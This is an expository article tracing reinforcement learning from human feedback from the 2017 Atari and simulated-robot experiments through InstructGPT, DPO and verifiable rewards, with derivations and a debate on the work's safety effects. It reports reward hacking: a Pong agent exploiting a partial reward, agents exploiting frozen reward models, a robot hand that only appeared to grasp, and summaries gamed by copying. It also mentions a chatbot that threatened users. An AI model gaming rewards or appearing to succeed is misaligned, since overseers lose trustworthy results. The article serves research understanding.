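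One reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues for the 2017 NIPS conference, a leading machine learning meeting, did not accept this explanation, arguing that synthetic comparisons should do strictly worse than the rewards they come from because they carry less information. But an agent that sees every reward still has to work out which of its actions earned it, and a learned reward may already partly identify those actions. Finn and colleagues had similarly found that their agents got round an obstacle more often with an inferred reward than with the true one. The reviewer had a stronger case in asking for a more rigorous analysis, because the conference version by Christiano and colleagues mentions two other possible causes, small changes in the relative scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied actions, but no experiment separates the three.

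Another reviewer suspected that people respond to something closer to the long-term value of a situation than to its immediate reward. That might help explain the result on Ant, but it can't explain the synthetic result, because the program compared only total reward.

The curves for human feedback call for some caution because each comes from a single training run, whereas the synthetic curves average five. Because time was short, one of the paper's authors, rather than a contractor, labelled the clips for the reaching arm and the half-cheetah. On Hopper, the agent improved unevenly after a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

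### Seven Atari games

Each Atari agent learned from 5,500 human comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about how many synthetic comparisons were used. One sentence, repeated in the conference version, gives 350, 700 and 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots. But the paper then describes agents with 3,300 synthetic comparisons, and reports that human feedback often did about as well as synthetic feedback with 40% fewer labels, which also works out to 3,300. The Atari runs therefore used thousands of synthetic comparisons, and the smaller numbers were probably copied from the passage on robots.

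The table shows how agents trained on synthetic comparisons did against agents trained on the real score.

| Game | Result with synthetic comparisons |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal; a score of about 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
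| Enduro | Hard to learn, as it was from the real score |

In most games, human comparisons did as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. If 5,500 human answers are worth 3,300 synthetic ones, each human answer is worth about 0.6 of a synthetic one. Christiano and colleagues thought the weaker results might be due to contractors making mistakes, or disagreeing with one another when several labelled the same run. Contractors also worked in bursts, so many of their answers might cover one short stretch of training and few the next.

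Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, and the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. They asked contractors to play each game for five minutes before comparing clips, but a 1.7-second clip of Qbert may still give too little context.

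In Enduro, human feedback worked better than the real score. The game awards points for passing other cars, but an agent that drives at random hardly ever passes one, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Synthetic comparisons share this weakness, because the program rates two clips as equal if neither contains any points. People preferred the clip in which the car was making progress towards passing another. This gave the agent a reward to learn from long before it passed its first car, and it eventually outscored the agent trained on the real score with the same algorithm. Its results were comparable to those of DQN, an older DeepMind algorithm for Atari games.

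OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, shows the reward model's predictions next to the games as the agents play. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predictions suggest that the agent had learned to value oxygen. In Breakout and Pong, the predictions rose before a reward arrived, which fits the idea that a learned reward reaches the agent earlier than the real one.

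### Behaviours with no reward function

The simulated robot Hopper learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. By the end of training, it could flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI said the robot had about 70 hours of experience in total, simulated much faster than real time.

OpenAI also tried to write a reward function for the same task. This took two hours and produced a robot that could flip, but less elegantly. The function was

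$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $p$ measures how hard its joints are working, and $s$ is the speed at which it slides backwards. The formula leaves out the landing. A person comparing two clips can prefer the tidier landing without having thought of it beforehand.

Christiano and colleagues taught two other behaviours in this way. The half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, again in under an hour. In Enduro, after about 1,300 comparisons, a car learned to keep level with the traffic instead of passing it. It did so for much of each episode but had trouble when the background changed.

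None of these behaviours had a score, so the evidence consists of videos and the authors' descriptions. The authors also gave all the feedback themselves. DeepMind's announcement (2017) could suggest otherwise, because it gives the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach with 30 minutes of feedback. Judging a backflip needs no expertise, but the people who judged this one had designed the system and knew how it used their answers.

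### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced six parts of the method, one at a time, to find out which mattered. They used synthetic comparisons throughout, 700 for each robot run and about 5,500 for each Atari run, and averaged the results of several runs.

The most revealing change was to gather all the comparisons at the beginning of training, which made the agents do badly. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. They kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

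An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and hardly ever wins a point. Comparisons between clips of its play therefore train the reward model to penalise misses but provide little information about the value of winning shots. An agent that maximises this partial reward will return every ball and gain nothing from ending the rally. Fresh comparisons would correct the error, since they would include clips of endless rallies beside clips in which somebody scores. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. This is also a case of reward hacking in which every human comparison was correct, but the reward model went wrong because its training data covered too little of what the agent would later do.

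Choosing clips at random instead of by disagreement made less difference than one might expect, and on some tasks it worked better. This is possibly because the pairs on which the models disagree most tend to be odd, and a reward model trained mainly on odd behaviour may learn too little about ordinary behaviour. Later studies have also examined which comparisons to request.

Christiano and colleagues also tried comparing single frames instead of clips, but only on the robots. They would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge clips of different lengths. With very short clips, contractors spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. With longer ones, the time grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano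 and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true, and chose clips of between one and two seconds.

They also replaced comparisons with scores. The program gave the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising its squared error. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, even though the scores were exact, probably because rewards vary so much in size. If a good clip is worth 200 and the model predicts 180, the squared error is 400. If two poor clips are worth 1 and 2 and the model predicts 2 and 1, the squared errors add up to only 2. Training then concentrates on the good clip, where the mistake hardly matters, and neglects the order of the poor ones, which the robot needs in order to start improving. A comparison records only which clip is better, so large rewards don't dominate training in the same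 way.

In the Atari games, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better. The experimenters had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the model mostly had to predict whether points went up or down. The experiment did not test whether people are better at giving comparisons than scores, since a program supplied both.

For the two remaining changes, Christiano and colleagues used one reward model instead of three, which also meant choosing queries at random, and removed the penalty on large weights. They plotted the results of both changes but drew no general conclusion from them.

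### How much feedback, and at what price?

Christiano and colleagues said that people judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. In the Atari runs, each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. Christiano and colleagues' abstract on the conference's website gives about 0.1%, which is too low for these runs. People watched a larger share of the shorter runs. The 900 pairs of clips for the backflip add up to about 45 minutes, roughly 1% of the robot's 70 hours of behaviour.

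In the June version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues also estimated the cost of an Atari run. A run took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost about $700 a month, so the computing cost was roughly $25. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that because the two costs were now similar, reducing feedback further would bring diminishing returns. Halving the comparisons would cut the $61 total by only $18.

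That argument depends on how long a judgement takes. At about four seconds each, the judgements cost only $11 more than the computing. If each took an hour, 5,000 of them would cost about $36,000, and reducing the amount of feedback would matter as much as before.

The estimate also covers only a successful run. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an independent attempt to rebuild the system as a side project. Rahtz expected the project to take three months, but it took eight and required about $850 of rented computing, on top of free use of a university's machines. The rebuilt system learned from synthetic comparisons to move a dot to the middle of a square and to play Pong. It also learned from human comparisons to keep level with the other cars in Enduro, one of the behaviours that Christiano and colleagues had taught without a reward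 function.

Rahtz spent most of the time finding mistakes. No training run succeeded for a couple of months because of an error in how the program scaled the rewards and the images. The reward model had been predicting preferences accurately all along, so its accuracy didn't reveal the error. Later, Rahtz corrected a different mistake, in which a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training was switching off different parts for the two clips in a pair. The correction stopped the agent from learning at all, although the reward model's accuracy looked exactly the same.

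A reward model can therefore predict people's choices well and still be useless for training. A conference reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Christiano and colleagues reported how well the agents performed, which is what ultimately matters, but a developer whose agent fails also needs to know whether the reward model caused the failure.

Rahtz's experience is also relevant to the single runs with human feedback. Settings that had seemed reliable on the moving dot, the simplest task in the project, worked in only one of three repeated runs. A method that works one time in three will more often than not fail in a single run, so the failure on Qbert is weak evidence that people can't teach that game through short clips. The successes are stronger evidence, because a single good run shows that human comparisons can be enough, and the near match on all eight robot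 tasks would be hard to get by luck. But a single good run doesn't show how often a developer should expect the method to work.

### The last step of the 2016 ladder

Within a year, the experiments reached the last step of the 2016 proposals, in which a person directly gives feedback to a robot learning to move, though only in simulation. The proposals called for locomotion because its reward is complex, but the true rewards for the eight standard tasks were simple formulas in the robot's position and speed. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler reward model could have learned them. The backflip is closer to the kind of task proposed in 2016, but it has no true reward to score the robot against.

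The method combined two of the algorithms sketched in 2016. The agent filled in missing rewards with a model's predictions, and it queried people about the behaviour that seemed most informative. It could also send queries about clips already recorded, which the agents of Krueger and colleagues could not do. Two of the conference reviewers considered the method a small advance on earlier work with preferences, and Christiano and colleagues described scale as their main contribution. Scale mattered for the oversight problem because, although Akrour's group had needed only about 15 rankings for its tasks, nobody had shown that so little human attention could train an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice.

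The main departure from the proposals was that people gave comparisons and the agent never saw a true reward. In the test with exact scores, the agent instead saw true numerical rewards for a small share of its behaviour and learned from predicted rewards for the rest. The on-screen score was hidden in the Atari games. Christiano and colleagues included this test to find out whether comparisons were worth using, but it also serves as a version of the hidden-reward experiment from the proposals.

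In the experiments proposed in 2016, the few rewards an agent could see were supposed to be reliable enough to expose a misleading proxy. The 2017 agents had no such check on the people who judged them. OpenAI acknowledged that its method was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks right, and reported that a robot hand had learned to appear to grasp an object without actually grasping it.

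## How did the method become the way to train language models?

The 2017 agents began by acting at random, and people could only choose between the clips those agents produced. Some Atari games are too hard to learn this way. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past several traps before scoring any points, so an untrained agent produces hardly any clips worth preferring. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI solved this by first showing the agent how to play. OpenAI later trained language models in the same order, first on examples and then on comparisons.

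### Demonstrations before comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert game tester, then learned from comparisons of short clips, as in the 2017 experiments. A program supplied most of the comparisons, up to 6,800 per run. With only about 1,000 comparisons, these agents did better in seven of the nine games than agents that just imitated the recordings. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

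Human contractors did worse than the program in three games. To encourage exploration, they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless movements to collect the predicted reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also marked the agent down for dying, although dying does not lower the game's score.

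Ibarz and colleagues then tested the learned rewards by taking the finished reward model from a successful run, freezing it, and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was finished from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly.

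In the 2017 Pong failure, the reward model had been trained only on an untrained agent's play. The frozen models had learned from an entire successful run, but new agents could still exploit them, probably because a new agent tries things the old one never did. When people kept giving feedback during training, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the researchers found no lasting reward hacking in those runs.

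### What language required

Christiano later said that he tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but that the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team at OpenAI for this work in 2018. The team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), for which it trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time.

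A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{113}$ ways to continue a passage by 24 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. By contrast, an Atari agent chooses from 18 actions, and even random play is recognizable as a game. Nobody could teach a system to write by comparing random strings, so the policy had to start as a pretrained model, which had already learned to predict text from the internet. The reward model started from the same network, with a new final layer that outputs a number, because rating text also requires knowledge of language.

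People also now compared whole pieces of writing that followed the same prompt, instead of robot clips, and the reward model gave each piece one reward at the end. This removed two difficulties with the clips. Two answers to one prompt start from the same point and are both complete, so it no longer matters whether people judge the reward or the decisions. The missing zero point also becomes harmless, because adding a constant to the reward for every answer gives the model no reason to write longer or shorter answers.

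Reading takes longer than watching a clip, so Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations at a time. The person read the prompt once and picked the best. For this they extended the Bradley–Terry formula to four options, with the probability of choosing continuation $b$ given by

$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

They had first tried asking for scores from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to better writing, much as Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009.

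### Keeping the model close to where it started

A reward model knows little about text unlike the samples it learned from. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without any restraint to please a program that rates how positive a text is, it wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They prevented this with a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. For a prompt $x$, training maximises

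$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the reference model, $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x,y)$ is the predicted reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on answers that $\rho$ would rarely give. For the cheerful continuations, the researchers adjusted $\beta$ to keep the divergence near 10. A typical continuation was then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely under the trained model as under the reference. Each continuation had 24 tokens, so each token was on average about one and a half times as likely.

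The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective gives

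$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The better answer has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%. The table shows why the model does not raise it further.

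| Probability of the better answer | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds would rise to 22,000 to 1.

The penalty coefficient $\beta$ also determines how much damage an error in the reward model can do. Suppose the reward model rates a piece of gibberish 10 points above an ordinary answer, and the reference model is $e^{60}$ times less likely to write the gibberish. At $\beta=0.5$, the gibberish's odds against the ordinary answer rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, so it remains extremely rare. At $\beta=0.1$, they rise by a factor of $e^{100}$, and the model writes almost nothing else. The penalty limits how far the model can follow a mistaken reward but doesn't correct the mistake, and training too hard against a reward model (overoptimisation)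 remained a problem for every later system.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

The method worked well when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write in a particular style. People preferred the continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's in 88% of cases when the goal was cheerfulness and 86% when it was vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices instead made no clear difference. People judged only the style, and the KL penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

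The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 human choices, the model had learned mainly to copy. In its summaries of Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences were copied whole from the post, and in its summaries of news articles, 98% were copied whole from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they slightly preferred an even simpler method, which copied the first three sentences of the text.

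Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original model. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had given no instruction against copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences because this was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Two of the researchers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. OpenAI acknowledged in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the models had matched the labellers' preferences but not always the researchers' own.

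In one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest ratings while still writing natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run.

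### Better labels for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to improve the quality of the labels. In the earlier summary experiments, people had judged the latest model's output while training continued. A fault in any part of that system stopped the rest, and a careless labeller's answers could enter the training data before anyone noticed. They instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the model between batches. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

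The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. That supervised model served as the reference for the KL penalty. After training on a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, the smaller model wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. People preferred the larger feedback model's summaries even more often, but those summaries were also longer. After adjusting for length, the figure was about 65%.

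ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only 50% of the time, the same as chance, on the better summaries from the feedback model. The learned reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the feedback model's summaries.

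This took far more labour than the games. Stiennon and colleagues reported thousands of hours of labelling. If the comparisons took 2,000 hours, each would have needed nearly two minutes, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of Atari clips. The reinforcement learning for the larger model also took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. Because labels were so expensive, the team could not test how well the model would have done if people had spent the same effort writing good summaries for it to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons improve a supervised model, but it leaves open whether they are the best use of labellers' time.

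### InstructGPT

A model trained to predict internet text may continue a question with more questions, since that is how many web pages go on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. They started with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and hired about 40 contractors. Training had three stages:

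1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 more prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained it on the predicted rewards, with a KL penalty for departing from the first-stage model. Nobody labelled these answers.

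A ranking of four answers yields 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the second stage produced at least 198,000 comparisons. The comparisons within a ranking overlap in the information they carry. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of them holds at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could hold 36 bits. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model was trained on each answer up to eight times in one pass and overfitted. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

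The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even to train the largest policy, which had 175 billion, because a reward model of that size took a lot of compute and could be unstable. Since comparisons don't set a zero point for the rewards, the team shifted them so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. People even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but showed no significant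 improvement on tests of social bias.

The training made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax, and they removed most of it by continuing to train on ordinary text during the third stage.

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had learned more than the habits of one team. But both groups came from the same hiring companies, and neither had written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. During training, contractors put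 helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm, while in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

The table compares InstructGPT with the system that trained robots and game players five years earlier.

| | 2017 robots and games | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained policy | GPT-3, after imitating written answers |
| Thing compared | Two clips of one to two seconds | Four to nine whole answers to the same prompt |
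| Timing of labels | Throughout training, at a falling rate | In separate rounds, mostly on answers from supervised models |
| Query selection | Pairs on which the reward models disagreed most | Answers sampled to customers' and contractors' prompts |
| Reward models | Three, averaged | One |
| Penalty | None for leaving the starting policy | KL penalty at each token |

Ibarz and colleagues had already stopped choosing queries by disagreement, because doing so slowed training and worked no better than choosing at random. The loss of continuous feedback is more surprising, given what happened with frozen reward models in Atari. The KL penalty partly replaces that feedback by keeping the policy near the answers that people have judged. InstructGPT's designers could also repeat the last two stages with answers from the newest model, though most of their comparisons used answers from earlier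 models.

### Weekly feedback and ChatGPT

Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, put more emphasis on repeating the training process. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human comparisons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this helps because a reward model that learned from an early policy's mediocre answers becomes unreliable about the better answers that come later. However, every round needs more human labour. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, the Anthropic team found that feedback training improved performance on almost all standard language tests.

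Bai and colleagues also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the best policy gives exactly this relationship in a simple case. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves the whole curve up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ without changing its width, and the divergence is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. Therefore

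$$\text{gain in reward}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 1, a divergence of 2 raises the reward by 2 units, and a divergence of 8 raises it by 4. The first improvements need little divergence, but each further one takes the model much further from text that the reward model has seen.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

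### Direct preference optimisation

InstructGPT's third stage is the hardest to run, because it requires the policy to keep generating answers while a reward model scores them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It relies on the equation that expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

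On its own, this equation is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the difference is

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)},$$

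and the model gives that preference a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Training adjusts the language model itself to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, using the loss

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

In the example with two answers, suppose that people choose the better one 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so $m$ is 0 and the predicted preference is 50%. Training raises the probability of the better answer until $m$ reaches 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the policy then favors the better answer by odds of $e^2$ to 1, a probability of 88%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach the same probability. The policy therefore chooses the better answer more often than people do, and would match their 73% only if $\beta$ were 1.

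The equivalence is exact only if the language model can represent the best policy, the comparisons cover the answers that matter, and people sometimes disagree. If everyone always chooses the same one of two answers, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, and the policy moves towards never giving the other, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Developers often apply the method to public collections of comparisons, including ones gathered from a different model. If the original reference model isn't available, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first training a substitute on the preferred answers. Developers who train only on an existing collection go without the fresh feedback that fixed exploits in the Atari experiments, but they can still collect new comparisons and train again. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two later variants. Identity policy optimisation uses pairwise preferences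 without assuming a reward model, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation needs only a label on each answer, desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs.

### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check some answers without a model of human judgement. It can compare the final result of a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run code on a set of tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, these checks provide the reward. A program computes the reward, as in most of the 2016 proposals, but the model now receives it for every attempt.

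In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described using such rewards to train R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. For a preliminary version, DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format. It avoided learned reward models because the model might exploit them during large-scale training, and retraining them would take more computing. For the finished R1, DeepSeek also used reward models for preferences, to make it more helpful and less harmful on general requests. In a fuller account in *Nature* later that year, DeepSeek reported adding preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

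This recipe trains reasoning mainly with rewards checked by a program, and uses learned preferences to shape the rest. The customer prompts behind InstructGPT suggest that the rest is large, since about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions, the kinds of task that are easiest to score automatically. No program can check whether a story about a frog is wise or a letter of condolence is kind. Checkable rewards can also be mere proxies for correctness, since code that passes the available tests may still be wrong.

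### Did the work make AI safer?

Christiano, who had left OpenAI in early 2021, defended his work on RLHF in a post in January 2023. He wrote that when he began, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it later. He wanted to show that the basic method worked and then move on to harder problems, such as judging work that people cannot evaluate unaided. More ambitious proposals use many of the same parts, especially a reward learned from an expensive overseer. Building the simple version would also let researchers study real failures instead of arguing about hypothetical ones.

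He rejected the objection that RLHF had dangerously accelerated AI by making it more profitable. He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He didn't claim that all such research was good for safety, and thought each project should show that it addressed an important failure.

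Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed an obstacle to commercial use. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners by saying offensive things, and RLHF gave developers finer control over what chatbots said than written examples could. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. Apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, he knew of no other leading laboratory that had built its own RLHF system by then.

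Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, conversational and based on a much better model than the public had seen. He thought that training on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited two OpenAI models, one trained with supervised learning and the other with RLHF, that seemed to differ only modestly on similar tasks. In February, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening its users. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Someone else blamed poor training data, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

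The InstructGPT results favour Habryka on one point, since labellers preferred InstructGPT to the largest model trained only on written answers about 73% of the time, which is more than a slight improvement. But InstructGPT was trained on all the rankings as well as the written answers. Neither that experiment nor the one on summaries tested how good a supervised model would have become with the same amount of additional human work, and Christiano's claim that imitation could have done nearly as well depends on the answer.

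Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about investment than it first appeared. Habryka was comparing a $10 billion increase with total AI spending of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of that size. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka thought it was 8 to 16. Habryka worried even more that the release had drawn large, less careful companies into the field.

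Christiano considered the objection about investment weaker than the objection that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime. The next steps, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, had to wait for larger language models. He had expected this research to become productive with models about 100 times smaller than it needed.

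## Can fewer human comparisons do the same work?

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimated that one person would need about four years to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each. The 2016 proposals contained two ideas for reducing this work. An agent could request only the labels that would teach it most, and it could also learn from unlabelled behaviour. Researchers have since tried both ideas with comparisons.

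### Choosing which question to ask

Suppose the office robot has three reward models, each equally likely to be right, and can ask a person to compare the behaviours in one of two pairs. The table gives each model's probability that the person will prefer the first behaviour in each pair.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust the desk first, or the shelf first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
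| Sweep dirt under the rug, or leave it on the floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

The simplest rule picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, which is the one whose average prediction has the highest entropy, $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The entropy is 1 bit for the dusting and 0.95 bits for the dirt, so the robot asks about the dusting, even though it learns almost nothing from one more answer on an evenly split pair. In the Oxford master's thesis *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) compares this to asking someone to label a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

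The disagreement rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 picks the better question, since the variance of the predictions is 0 for the dusting and 0.14 for the dirt. A third rule uses expected information gain, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe as the ideal. It subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew which model was right:

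$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}H(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction of model $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average. The gain is $1-1=0$ for the dusting and $0.95-0.47=0.48$ bits for the dirt.

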